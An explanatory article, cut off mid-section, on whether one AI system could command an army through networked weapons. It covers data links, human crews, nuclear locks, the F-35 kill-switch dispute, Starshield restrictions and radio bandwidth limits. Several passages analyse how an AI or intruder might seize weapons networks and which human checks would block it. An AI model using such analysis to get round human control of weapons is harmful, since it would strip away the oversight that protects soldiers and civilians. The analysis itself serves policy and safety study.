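# Centralised AI command of networked weapons: the technical and organisational obstacles

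## What centralised AI command of weapons means

Under centralised AI command, one AI system, or many copies acting on one set of instructions, decides what a large part of an armed force does and sends the orders. No government has announced that it runs its forces this way. But modern weapons carry radios, computers and electronic controls, and armed forces are connecting these electronics through common networks. The US military is also bringing AI agents (software that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks) into the staff work behind its orders. These changes have made it a practical question whether one AI could command an army through the electronics in its weapons, and what obstacles it would face.

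Suppose an AI in a data centre receives a report that an enemy column is crossing a river. It orders a drone to strike the lead vehicle, a crewed tank to block the road on the near bank, and an artillery battery to shell the bridge.

The drone depends least on people. If its radio picks up the message, the message carries the right codes and the flight computer accepts a new destination from outside, the drone turns. It can also release a weapon only if the message can reach the release mechanism. The tank depends on its crew, who read the order on a screen, decide whether they believe it, and drive or stay put. The artillery battery is between the two. Its order arrives as data in a computer that handles fire missions. The US Army's version is the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, which the glossary of the LT2 Portal, a US military website, classes as a command and control system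 for fire support. On most guns soldiers still load the shells, and a battery that has fired its stock needs trucks to bring more.

The US Army is already testing parts of such a system. *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* (Osborn, 2026) describes tanks, drones and artillery exchanging data over the Army's new network, Next Generation Command and Control. The article is promotional, and it gives the time from detection to attack as milliseconds in one place and seconds in another. The officer it quotes, Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division, is more measured. He says that calls for fire travel faster than before and that every level of the division can read the same data, but that the commanding general still makes the decision.

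### Command, control and the equipment in between

Command and control is the authority to direct forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment used to exercise it. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, prefer the Pentagon dictionary's wording, "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander". Because the commander must be "properly designated", someone who broke into a military network and sent orders to its drones would be directing forces without having command of them.

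Australian doctrine separates command from control more sharply. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), it gives a commander responsibility, authority and accountability, and two tasks, to decide and to lead. Control is narrower and concerns carrying out orders. Software can plausibly take over the deciding, but it is much less clear how a program could be accountable for anything. "AI command" is therefore a slightly loose term for a machine that makes a commander's decisions while accountability rests with people, or with nobody.

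How centralised command is depends on who holds the right to decide. Hepworth and colleagues place armed forces on a scale from a single decision-maker to a wide distribution of authority, with nearly all real forces somewhere in the middle. Highly centralised command exists without AI. In air defence, according to an unofficial online *Military Dictionary*, "centralized control" means that a higher headquarters assigns targets directly to the units that fire. Centralised AI command would replace that headquarters with a machine and extend the practice from air defence to much of the force.

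Whether a central AI can fire a networked weapon depends on the weapon's data link and its fire control. A data link is a radio, satellite or cable connection that carries machine-readable messages between sensors, commanders and weapons. Fire control is the equipment and software that aim a weapon and release it. A distant computer may be connected to a weapon without being able to fire it. For example, a tank's data link may send messages only to the commander's screen, and only the gunner may be able to fire the gun.

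Onboard autonomy is a weapon's ability to continue its task without outside instructions. Hepworth and colleagues note that it comes in degrees. The best-known threshold comes from a Pentagon directive, which calls a weapon autonomous if it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A drone with enough onboard autonomy can finish its mission after losing its data link, but a central commander cannot redirect it or call it back while the link is down.

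### From sensing to resupply

Between the column at the river and the shells on the bridge lie seven steps.

| Link in the chain | What has to happen | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A camera, a radar or a soldier detects the column | Cloud, camouflage, decoys |
| Reporting | The detection reaches the AI in a form it can read | Incompatible formats, secrecy rules, a lost connection |
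| Deciding | The AI chooses targets, weapons and timing | A false picture, or a bad plan from a true one |
| Authorising | Someone with the right to permit force permits it | A commander refuses, or the weapon rejects the code |
| Transmitting | The order reaches the weapon | Jamming, distance, a crowded channel |
| Acting | The weapon or its crew carries the order out | No electronic controls, or an unwilling crew |
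| Resupplying | Fuel, ammunition and spare parts arrive | Drivers, loaders and mechanics stop work |

Military documents usually describe this more briefly. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022), the public version of the US plan for joining up its services' networks, lists three functions: sense, make sense and act. "Act" covers both making a decision and sending it out. That shorthand is reasonable for a human commander with a working radio, but for a central AI it hides the points where an order is most likely to fail.

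Reporting often depends on manual work, even though it looks like the least troublesome link. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes operations centres where data comes in on several displays and analysts enter it by hand into another system. Staff call this "swivel chair" work. An AI that depends on those analysts receives data only as fast as they can enter it.

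An order takes effect only if all seven links in the chain work. If each link worked 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 70 per cent of orders would get through the whole chain (0.95⁷). If each worked 99 per cent of the time, about 93 per cent would get through. These figures are illustrative. Real links do not fail independently; for example, the same jammer can block both the report going in and the order coming out. A sender can also repeat a lost message, which raises the share of orders that get through.

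The links also fail at different speeds. A jammed data link stops an order at once, whereas a battery without supply trucks can go on firing until its ammunition runs out. Commanders can give authorisation in advance. The Department of Defense foresees "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", which an event would bring into force. This saves time in a crisis, but somebody still has to give the permission and guess what the circumstances will be.

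### Advising, assigning and ordering

An AI can play one of three increasingly direct roles in this chain. It can advise a commander, assign tasks that people approve, or issue orders that weapons carry out.

The US military's official position is that AI advises commanders. On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, launched a project called Agent Network. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, reported that its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders within seconds, while people still make the decisions about targets. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the early uses include predictive targeting and that people stay in supervisory roles. The project's full remit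 is wider, covering battle management and decision support "from campaign planning through execution", according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

An AI that assigns tasks, rather than only listing options, matches a particular battery to a particular target, and an officer accepts or rejects the match. If weapons carry out the AI's orders directly, no one approves each order first, though a supervisor may still be able to interrupt. Writers on autonomous weapons use similar terms, which Simonetti and Tripodi take from the analyst Paul Scharre. A human is "in the loop" if the machine stops and waits for approval, "on the loop" if the machine proceeds but a person can step in, and "out of the loop" if no one can step in. These terms describe a person's relation to a single machine, but centralised AI command raises the same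 issue for a whole force, where one supervisor might be watching thousands of orders.

Officers can go from approving targets to merely watching the system without anyone deciding on the change. Officials of the XVIII Airborne Corps, a large US Army formation, told GAO that their targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in one operation and that advanced AI tools might raise this to 5,000. The larger number is only a hope. One officer approving targets around the clock would have about 26 minutes for each at 55 a day, but 17 seconds at 5,000. Unless the number of officers also grows, approval at that pace would be little more than a formality.

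Elsewhere, commanders are moving the line on purpose. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the US Army's cyber force, said in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) that his staff decide for each task whether an agent may do it alone or a human should check it. He said that a human checks everything for now, and that the agents will get more freedom as they prove reliable. His agents work on computer networks, but the method would carry over to weapons.

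The War on the Rocks commentary *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (2026) argues for placing AI agents under human commanders at many levels, on models that the units themselves control. An army built that way could use AI widely without having a central AI.

### Granted by a government, or taken

A government could grant central control by law or by order. A person or an AI system could also take it without authority, for instance with stolen credentials or through a model that many units already trust. Arguments about AI-enabled coups concern this second possibility.

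Nobody has granted an AI such a role, but governments do centralise control of suitable weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters. The target date for its first operational capability is October 2027. A human commander will lead it, but it would put many of the weapons that most readily take electronic orders under one authority.

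The same obstacle can be harder for an intruder to overcome than for a government. A government can rewire a tank, pay for more satellites and order crews to comply. An intruder has to use the network as it is, while being watched by people who may shut it down. Requiring a tank crew to read and believe an order is inconvenient for a government, but it protects against an intruder. Crews may not always obey a government either. Hepworth and colleagues cite research by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the machines than in teams where a machine directed the humans. What cadets say they would do is weak evidence of how soldiers would act in a war, but it is relevant wherever an order has to pass through a crew.

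### Why armed forces want the connections, and why some people fear them

The main US effort to connect forces is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. "Joint" refers to the services working together, "combined" to allies, and "all-domain" to land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The effort began in 2019 as JADC2, and the Pentagon added "combined" in 2023.

CJADC2 sounds like the name of a machine, and officials have sometimes described it as one. *DOD Officials Discuss Advancements in Joint All-Domain Command, Control* (Vergun, 2022), an official news article, called it "a system being developed" to connect any sensor to any shooter. Three years later, GAO described it as a concept for connecting selected US assets and allies, meant to guide what many separate organisations buy. A senior Air Force official told GAO's auditors that people now largely regard the slogan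 "every sensor-to-every shooter" as unrealistic and unhelpful. GAO also found that the Pentagon still lacked a framework for steering investment or measuring progress.

The concept is also not a blueprint for a central AI commander. The Pentagon set out twelve functions for it in October 2024. One is to generate possible courses of action and select the best, which an AI might well do. Another is to decentralise execution through mission-type orders, which give subordinates an aim and let them choose the method.

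Officials most often give speed as the aim. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, said in C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's JADC2 strategy focuses on approach* (2022) that the purpose was to dramatically speed up information sharing and decision-making. *Connected combat* (2025), an article in the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems, gives the standard example. An Army radar detects incoming missiles, and minutes pass while operators relay the warning by voice to Navy ships and Air Force interceptors that could help. With a shared picture, all three services see the missiles at the same time.

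Sharing also makes it possible to allocate scarce weapons better. Two batteries that do not know each other's plans may both fire an interceptor at the same missile and leave another untouched. According to USNI News' *Report to Congress on Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022), which presents a study by the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon compares this to Uber, whose software matches passengers with drivers. The military software would match targets with weapons.

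There is some evidence of a gain. US Central Command told GAO that new data-sharing tools let it identify and act on ten times as many targets within 24 hours. That figure is the command's own, and the increase is an improvement only if the targets are right. Faster supply planning may matter as much in a long campaign. By joining two large data systems, the Pentagon let planners see at once whether supplies could support a proposed operation. Previously, they had combined the answers in documents and slides.

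The fear is that leaders who can see the whole battlefield will try to control all of it. Simonetti and Tripodi compare the older kind of commander to a coach and the networked kind to a chess player moving pawns. They point out that in 2003 higher headquarters could follow the 1st Marine Division's advance through Iraq from afar, and the division's commander kept his freedom only because his superiors chose to leave it to him. In Afghanistan, the commander of the whole theatre often had to approve a target, even when a squad or platoon carried out the operation. They expect AI to strengthen this tendency, already present with human commanders, since leaders may treat its recommendations as an oracle's, bypass their experienced staff and find preventive war more tempting.

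Hepworth and colleagues argue the opposite, that the growing volume of digital information is shifting forces towards more decentralised command. The same network can bring every sensor's data to top commanders or to a lieutenant, so the choice between centralised and decentralised command is one of policy. Simonetti and Tripodi have the better historical examples, but these show what human leaders do with a clear view and a working connection, and an enemy will attack both. The Military Embedded Systems article warns that cloud networks become targets for cyberattack and that links which work in training may fail under jamming. The Department of Defense wants to eliminate single points of failure, meaning parts whose loss stops the whole system, and to have staffs train with communications badly damaged or gone.

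### What share, under what conditions, for how long

The question "Could an AI command an army?" is too vague to answer usefully without specifying what share of the force would have to obey, under what conditions and for how long.

The share is easy to overstate because it is easier to count connections than to tell whether orders would be carried out. *US Army to Roll Out Next-Gen C2 to All Divisions* (Smith, 2026) reports that the US Army plans to extend its new command network to all 11 of its divisions within five years, at two or three a year. An order could then reach every division electronically, but most of what happened next would still depend on what each weapon's electronics can do and on whether soldiers comply.

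A drone that responds to commands on a test range may receive none near an enemy jammer. The Army has begun to test under such conditions. *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes a division-scale exercise in May 2026 in which the 4th Infantry Division had to work through cyber and electromagnetic attacks. This is a harder test than a demonstration on a network that isn't under attack, though a real enemy would not be limited to the attacks the Army planned.

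The two routes differ most clearly in duration. Someone who seizes a drone network for an hour needs only the drones that crews have already fuelled and armed, but a government that hands its army to an AI for a whole war needs supply trucks, and people to load them, every day.

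## Which weapons can obey an electronic order

An electronic order can move a weapon only if the weapon has electronics that convert the order into movement. Most weapons in an ordinary brigade lack these electronics, so a central AI could not fire them even with a perfect connection.

### From the rifle to the autonomous drone

A rifle cannot receive an electronic order because its trigger, hammer and firing pin are mechanical. An AI can send an order to the soldier's radio or tablet instead. A few electronic sights block the shot until the aim is right, but a soldier still has to point the rifle and keep the trigger pressed.

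An electronic message can at least change the aim shown to a towed gun's crew. Modern howitzers such as the American M777 have a display showing the direction and elevation to set. The crew then turn the barrel by hand, ram the shell, load the propellant and pull a lanyard. Other artillery needs less manual work. Sweden's truck-mounted Archer loads and aims automatically while its crew sit in the cab.

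A crewed tank's gun already depends on a computer, which measures range with a laser, works out the aim and keeps the barrel steady as the tank moves. But the gunner operates that computer from controls inside the turret. A message from outside can put an enemy position or a new route on the commander's display, but the crew still have to drive, fire and, in the American Abrams, load each round by hand. An army could convert a tank to remote control much more easily than a rifle, though it would have to add machinery to drive the tank and, in some models, to load the gun.

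A crewed fighter is closer still to flying itself. Computers move its control surfaces, and in some American fighters they briefly take over the steering to avoid hitting the ground. The US Air Force has let AI software fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, with pilots aboard who could take over. In an ordinary fighter, though, a message over the data link changes only what the pilot sees, such as a target, a threat or a suggested route. The pilot still has to steer, set the master arm switch and press the release.

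A missile with a mid-flight data link has no crew on board who could refuse an order, but a message can change its target only after people have loaded and launched it. Newer versions of the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile, for example, can receive a new target by satellite. Missiles also carry a safe-and-arm device, typically a barrier or switch that moves only when it senses the acceleration of a launch, so a message alone cannot arm the missile.

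Electronic messages can control almost everything on a remotely piloted drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, including its route, camera, targeting laser and weapon release. The pilot works from a console that may be thousands of kilometres away, so an AI connected to that console would have nearly all the pilot's powers. The physical safeguards are on the airfield, where people attach the missiles and pull out the safety pins before take-off.

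An autonomous drone needs fewer messages because it steers itself. It might accept an area to search, a type of target and a time to stop. However capable its onboard software is, a central AI can't change the target after launch unless the drone's designers provided a way to do so.

### Stopping, deceiving and directing

"Control" of a weapon can mean the power to stop it working, to feed it false information, or to direct it. These powers require very different amounts of access, but people who argue about who controls a weapon often mix them up.

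Disabling one essential part of a weapon can stop it, but directing the weapon requires control of all its essential parts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a drone depends on five parts, which are its radio, login codes, navigation, flight computer and weapon release. The government that owns the drone already controls all five, while an intruder has a 30 per cent chance of gaining control of each one, independently of the others. The intruder then has about an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of controlling at least one part, which is enough to spoil the mission, but only about a 0.24 per cent chance (0.3⁵) of controlling all five. The gap is narrower in practice because real parts are less independent, and one stolen administrator's password may open several of them.

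Being able to disrupt a weapon is different from being able to command it, as Ukraine found in October 2026. Many of its drones communicate through Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite service. According to Associated Press' *Presidential adviser says Ukraine is in talks to lift speed limit* (2026), the service began without warning to disconnect any terminal moving faster than 160 kilometres per hour. Ukraine uses Starshield to control interceptor drones, which chase Russian jet-powered drones that fly at more than 400 kilometres per hour. Whoever set the limit could make an interception fail without having the codes to steer the interceptor, but could not use the limit to send it somewhere else.

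It remains unclear who ordered the restriction. SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, said that the US government controls Starshield, and President Trump denied ordering any restriction. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) quotes an analyst who attributes the decision to the Pentagon, as the customer. The chronology in *Who Decides Whether Ukraine's Drones Can Fly?* (Boserup, 2026) includes two conflicting press reports, one that Musk gave the order and one that an instruction came from inside the White House. President Zelensky said on 24 October that normal speeds had returned, and on 12 November that the limit was back. *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin* (Altman, 2026) reports that a SpaceX official called this false and said nothing had changed. Altman could not verify the Ukrainian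 claim.

The damage is just as hard to measure. Boserup cites a count from five preliminary Ukrainian reports in which the defenders shot down or suppressed 362 of 477 jet-powered drones, or 76 per cent. Nobody has established when the renewed limit began, so the count can't show its effect. However, a Ukrainian regimental commander described failed missions and lost drones after the October interruption.

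Feeding a weapon false information takes more access than cutting it off, because the information has to arrive in the right format from a source that the crew or the software accepts. The result is also less certain, since a tank commander may look out of the hatch and see that the reported enemy isn't there. An autonomous drone may have no such check. If it attacks whatever matches its target file, someone who rewrites the file in effect chooses the target, so deceiving the drone is almost the same as directing it.

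Security writers disagree about whether to worry more about the power to stop weapons or the power to direct them. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2021) worried about stopping them in *Hacking Weapons Systems*, a comment on an essay by the researcher Lukasz Olejnik. He argued that there is no reason to think weapons software has fewer flaws than other software, and asked readers to consider a future in which the technology simply doesn't work. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry more about directing machines. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, they warn that millions of civilian robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary, who could disable driverless cars to cause traffic jams or instruct them to crash.

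Vermeer and colleagues exclude military robots in warfare from their paper, but their argument still applies to any weapon that already has a motor for every movement and a computer that accepts updates. A Reaper drone nearly fits this description. A towed howitzer doesn't, because it has no mechanical arm to lift shells and a software update can't add one.

### What a permissive action link can and cannot do

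The best-known electronics built purely to prevent a weapon's use are permissive action links, the electronic locks on nuclear weapons. They prevent a weapon from being armed until someone enters the correct code, which is held by higher authority. According to War on the Rocks, the locks are meant to keep warheads and bombs safe in transit and storage.

The United States developed the locks to keep control of its nuclear bombs in Europe. Around 1960, American inspectors found allied aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs aboard and allied pilots in the cockpits. At one airfield, the only visible sign of US control was one American sentry with a carbine. The first locks were mechanical, with three-digit combinations. Later ones are electronic and take six or twelve digits, and a single transmitted code can unlock a whole group of weapons. Too many wrong guesses disable the weapon.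 Designers buried the lock inside the warhead so that trying to wire around it ruins the warhead.

Opening the lock is only one step towards an explosion. An aircraft still has to carry a bomb to its target, and a crew has to release it. Power can then reach the detonators only after separate safety switches receive two inputs: a coded signal from the operator and sensor evidence that the weapon is following the expected flight path. B-1 bomber crews on nuclear alert took off with the permissive action links already unlocked, and a second coded device kept them from using the bombs until an authorisation arrived.

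An AI that held every unlocking code could make the weapons usable, but the codes alone wouldn't aim or launch them. Withholding the codes would stop every locked weapon at once. The codes matter more in a missile silo, where most of the remaining steps are electronic and the launch officers are the main human barrier.

Any such lock can fail in two ways. Nautilus Institute's *cyber operations and nuclear weapons* describes the requirement as "always-never": an arsenal must always be ready when a legitimate authority orders its use, and never be usable by accident or by anyone else. Weapons that can be used at a moment's notice are more likely to be used by mistake, while heavily safeguarded weapons are more likely to be destroyed or out of action in a crisis. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff made the same objection when engineers first proposed the locks, arguing that no single device could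 improve both safety and readiness.

Suppose two officers each hold a key to a weapon. Each is unreachable 5 per cent of the time and would turn the key wrongly once in 1,000 occasions, and their failures are independent. If the weapon needs both keys, a wrongful launch happens once in a million occasions, but nearly 10 per cent of genuine orders fail. If either key is enough, only one genuine order in 400 fails, but the risk of a wrongful launch rises to about one in 500. Giving both keys to copies of the same AI would make the key holders easy to reach. But the copies would probably make the same errors, so the one-in-a-million figure, which depends on independent failures, would no longer hold.

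Armed forces have often put making sure a weapon can be fired when ordered ahead of preventing its unauthorised use. The US Navy long did without permissive action links on its submarine missiles, partly because a submerged submarine is hard to reach by radio, and relied on procedures that involved much of the crew. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, and that crews confirmed this setting as part of their launch checklist until 1977. The Air Force replied that it had never used such a code to enable a missile. This doesn't really contradict Blair, because the Air Force has never launched a Minuteman in war.

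### The F-35 and the alleged kill switch

The United States acknowledges that it can lock its nuclear bombs. Critics suspected that the F-35 fighter also had a hidden lock, though nobody has shown that one exists. Suspicion spread in March 2025, after the United States cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, and European newspapers asked whether it could also shut down the F-35s it had sold to allies. According to Breaking Defense (2025), two allies were by then publicly reconsidering which fighters they would need.

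All the direct evidence is against the F-35 having a kill switch. The Pentagon's F-35 Joint Program Office said on 18 March, "There is no kill switch," in a statement carried by Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*. Belgium's chief of defence said that he had no indication of one and that the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft". The Swiss defence ministry said that nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics from outside. Militarnyi's *Pentagon Denies Existence of ‘Kill Switch’ for F-35 Fighter Jets* examined the two systems that worried people most, the aircraft's logistics network and its data link to other F-35s, and concluded that both carry data but are not designed to control the aircraft.

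These witnesses all had a stake in the answer. The manufacturer and the Pentagon want to sell the aircraft, and the Belgian and Swiss governments had already chosen it. Independent checking is nearly impossible. *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"* (Thubron, 2026) cites Ken Munro of the security firm Pen Test Partners, who pointed out that researchers can't buy an F-35 to take apart, so its flaws are unlikely to become public. The lack of evidence for a switch therefore proves less than it would for a phone. Still, a switch would need either a radio message that the aircraft accepts in flight or hidden code that ground crews load with an update, and nobody has produced a sign of either.

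Dependence on American support is much better documented. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* describes how it works. Before a mission, ground crews load the aircraft with mission data files, which contain models of enemy radars and other intelligence. The aircraft uses these files to identify threats and plot the route on which it is hardest to detect. A US facility programs and tests the files for most foreign customers, and US policy bars those customers from independent testing outside the continental United States. The files reach the aircraft through a logistics network called ALIS, which the Pentagon is replacing with ODIN. An F-35 without current files can take off, but it is easier to find and shoot down.

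Spare parts are the slower constraint. Many of the F-35's electronic boxes are sealed, and owners have to send them back to designated facilities for repair. Even the United States, which runs the system, struggles to keep its aircraft working. Berliner Zeitung's *Streit um 88 F-35* (2026) cites GAO figures showing that only 44 per cent of the American fleet was fit for at least one type of mission in 2025, and 25 per cent for all types. A customer cut off from the supply chain would start with a similar share of usable aircraft, and that share would then fall.

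Sources disagree on how quickly a fleet would deteriorate without support. Militarnyi reports the Pentagon as saying that the aircraft could still fly and fight with the support systems disabled. TWZ expects a fleet without support to become unusable quickly, though perhaps not immediately. The two claims are compatible if the Pentagon means the first days and TWZ means the months after. Neither estimates how many sorties or weeks the aircraft would remain usable, which a customer would need to know to judge how much freedom it has.

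An attacker could also use the same network to deceive the pilot. TWZ has warned that a cyberattack on ALIS or ODIN might feed bad information to the aircraft. If a mission data file left out an air defence radar, the planned route could lead the pilot into its range, even though the pilot remained in full control of the aircraft. This is probably the closest an outsider could get to directing a crewed fighter.

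Some F-35 customers are more exposed than others. Israel negotiated the right to fly its F-35s outside the American network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, though it still needs parts from abroad. Turkey had no such protection. After it bought Russian air defence missiles, the United States expelled it from the programme in 2019 and withheld aircraft that Turkey had already paid for. This is firm evidence that the United States will deny F-35s to an ally, but it did so by refusing delivery rather than by interfering with the aircraft's electronics.

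In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested another way to escape this dependence. He said that an F-35's software could be "jailbroken" like an iPhone's, but declined to explain. Business Standard's *Dutch official's 'jailbreak' remark on US F-35 fighter jet sparks fears* notes that his remark does not imply that anyone has tried it. A successful jailbreak would remove outside control of the software but would not supply spare parts, and Thubron adds that it would probably end the customer's access to future upgrades. ODIN may reduce the dependence a little by official means. The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025) says it is less centralised than ALIS because customers disliked sharing sensitive data with the manufacturer.

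The Starshield dispute has since revived the argument. Makas (2026), in *F-35 kullanacak müttefik ülkeler tedirgin*, reports that the latest crisis in Ukraine has made NATO allies uneasy about an "emergency button" for the aircraft. Justin Bronk, an air power analyst at the British institute RUSI, accepts that the dependence on American support is real. But he argues, in a comment reproduced by TWZ, that a country which also relies on the United States for targeting, satellite communications and munitions has bigger problems than its mission data. He is right about the order of importance, but the F-35 is still dependent, and his point shows that other weapons are too.

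An AI commander that ran the support network of a crewed fighter fleet could gradually ground the aircraft, but it would still need the pilots to attack anything with them.

### The people behind uncrewed weapons

Uncrewed weapons fly with no one aboard, but like other weapons they need a crew on the ground. A soldier preparing a small attack drone fits a charged battery, straps on the explosive, connects the detonator and carries the drone to a clear patch of ground. A Reaper needs people to fuel it, arm it and inspect its engine, and a crew near the runway has traditionally handled take-off and landing. Missile launchers need reloading, often with a crane. When something breaks, a mechanic has to find the fault and have the right spare part.

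If these people stop working, whether because they refuse or because shelling has driven them away, the drones already in the air finish their flights and few others take off. Their control over the drones is mostly limited to preventing flights. A mechanic who won't change a battery can keep a drone on the ground but can't choose its target.

Engineers are automating some of this work. Civilian drones can already land on docking stations that recharge them, and armed forces are developing containers that store and launch many drones at a time. People still have to prepare the drones in these containers, but they can do it earlier. In June 2025 Ukraine launched more than a hundred attack drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases. Nobody had to stand beside the lorries at launch, but people had already built, armed and packed the drones and driven them there.

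### An invented brigade

The following inventory and all its numbers are invented. It describes two brigades, one conventional and one built mostly around drones. Neither has fighter jets, which belong to the air force. A weapon counts as remotely directable if a message can set its target or route with no person aboard or beside it.

| Class of weapon | Conventional brigade | Drone brigade | Remotely directable? |
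|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles and machine guns | 3,200 | 1,000 | No |
| Towed guns | 18 | 6 | No, the crew aims and fires |
| Tanks and other crewed armoured vehicles | 182 | 44 | No, messages reach a display |
| Missiles with a mid-flight data link | 20 | 50 | Yes, after a crew launches them |
| Remotely piloted drones | 60 | 1,900 | Yes |
| Autonomous drones | 20 | 2,000 | Yes, within what the software accepts |
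| **Total** | **3,500** | **5,000** | |
| **Remotely directable** | **100 (2.9%)** | **3,950 (79%)** | |

In the conventional brigade, an AI could direct about one weapon in 35. The share is this low largely because the count includes rifles. Without small arms it rises to 100 out of 300, or a third, so anyone who quotes such a percentage should say which weapons it counts. A count of weapons also does not measure firepower, and the 182 armoured vehicles would outgun the 80 drones in most fights.

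The AI could direct at most 79 per cent of the drone brigade's weapons. Many small drones can be controlled only from their own pilot's handset and have no connection to a wider network. If half the piloted drones were like this, the AI could direct 3,000 weapons, or 60 per cent.

Both figures fall if some weapons are not ready. Suppose a quarter of the drones are armed and charged at any moment, and no missile is in flight. The AI could then send out 20 drones from the conventional brigade, 0.6 per cent of its weapons, and 975 from the drone brigade, or 19.5 per cent, using the higher estimate. Preparing the drone brigade's other 2,925 drones would take a hundred ground crews a little over seven hours at 15 minutes a drone. If the crews left after the first launch, the AI could not use those drones.

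## Getting orders through jamming, distance and limited bandwidth

In the invented drone brigade, a central AI could send out 975 drones at once. To keep directing them in flight, it would have to receive their sensor data and send back new orders over radio and satellite links, which have limited bandwidth and which an enemy will try to jam.

### Why reports need more room than orders

An order can fit into a few hundred bits if the drone already carries a map and a list of possible tasks. The AI then needs to send only a position, a time, a task number and a code that proves the order is genuine. The drone can report its own position and battery charge in about the same space, but compressed video of ordinary quality from its camera needs roughly 2 million bits per second.

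If all 975 drones send video at that rate and each receives a 225-bit order every 12 seconds, the video adds up to 1.95 billion bits a second and the orders to about 18,000. The video therefore needs more than 100,000 times as much capacity. No commander would want that much video at once, but even if only one drone in a hundred sent any, it would still need far more capacity than the orders. Drones receive more data than they send mainly before launch, when crews load maps, target files and software.

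A drone with recognition software can send the word "tank" and a position instead of pictures. This saves nearly all the bandwidth the pictures would need, but the central AI then has no image to check whether the object is a tank.

Modern satellite links can carry far more data than older military radios, but they can still be overloaded. Jeans (2026), in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, cites a US Navy safety report on tests in California in April 2025, in which operators controlled several unmanned boats and flying drones over Starlink. The network had trouble handling the amount of data, and the Navy concluded that relying on it had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". The Navy also blamed radios and network equipment from two other companies.

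### How Link 16 divides up time

Link 16 is the data link that American and allied aircraft, ships and air defence units use to exchange positions, radar tracks and orders. Units on the same net (a group that shares a channel) take turns, with one transmitting in each time slot while the others listen. According to ADBR's *Tactical Data Link 16*, each slot lasts 7.8125 milliseconds, and 1,536 slots make up a 12-second frame. That is 128 slots a second.

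If every unit uses one slot per frame to report, and nobody sends anything else, 1,536 units can report every 12 seconds on one net. Real nets have room for fewer, because orders, radar tracks and the signals that keep the radios' clocks aligned also take up slots. A relay that repeats a message over a hill needs a second slot for it, so relaying every report once would halve the limit to 768 units.

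The invented brigade's 3,900 drones would need about 30 seconds to report once each. In that time a drone flying at 150 kilometres per hour covers more than a kilometre. Small drones don't carry Link 16 radios, which are too big and expensive for them, but any radio channel shared by many units has a similar limit.

Such a net cannot carry video. In the standard format a slot carries 225 bits, which gives the net 28,800 bits a second, and one video feed of 2 million bits a second would fill 69 nets. A denser format carries four times as much but is somewhat less resistant to jamming, and the feed would still fill 17 nets. A 50-kilobyte photograph would occupy a standard net for about 14 seconds.

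Several nets can work side by side. *Transmission Protocols*, a naval training text, lists 128 net numbers for Link 16, one of them reserved. But a radio can use only one net in any given time slot, so a commander's radio can't listen to all of them at once. Running nets in parallel also makes them easier to jam. According to *NCW 101* (2010), a primer on military networks, resistance to jamming falls in proportion to the number of such radios sharing the band.

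### Hills, horizons and satellites

Most battlefield radios need a nearly clear line of sight to the receiver. On flat ground, the curve of the Earth blocks the signal between two antennas 2 metres high when they are more than about 12 kilometres apart. If one of them is on a drone at 100 metres, the range grows to about 47 kilometres, but it shrinks again when the drone descends to attack.

Pilots of first-person-view (FPV) drones, small attack drones flown through video goggles, constantly have trouble keeping a radio connection. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, flew them for Ukraine for six months in 2024 and 2025. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes how the connection began to fail as the drone neared the ground, often up to 10 kilometres from its operator. A tall building or a hill in the wrong place could make a target unreachable.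 Sometimes the pilot flew the drone higher, pointed it at the target and hoped inertia would carry it there, which made the attack much less accurate.

Satellites can relay commands beyond the horizon. The older type of communications satellite stays above one point on the equator at a height of about 36,000 kilometres, so a command takes a quarter of a second to arrive and the operator sees the result half a second after sending it. This delay matters much more for steering a weapon through a window than for ordering it to search a forest. Starlink's satellites fly much lower, which cuts the delay to a few hundredths of a second. Each one covers a smaller area, so SpaceX needs many of them, and it had close to 10,000 by April 2026.

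### Why the nearer transmitter wins

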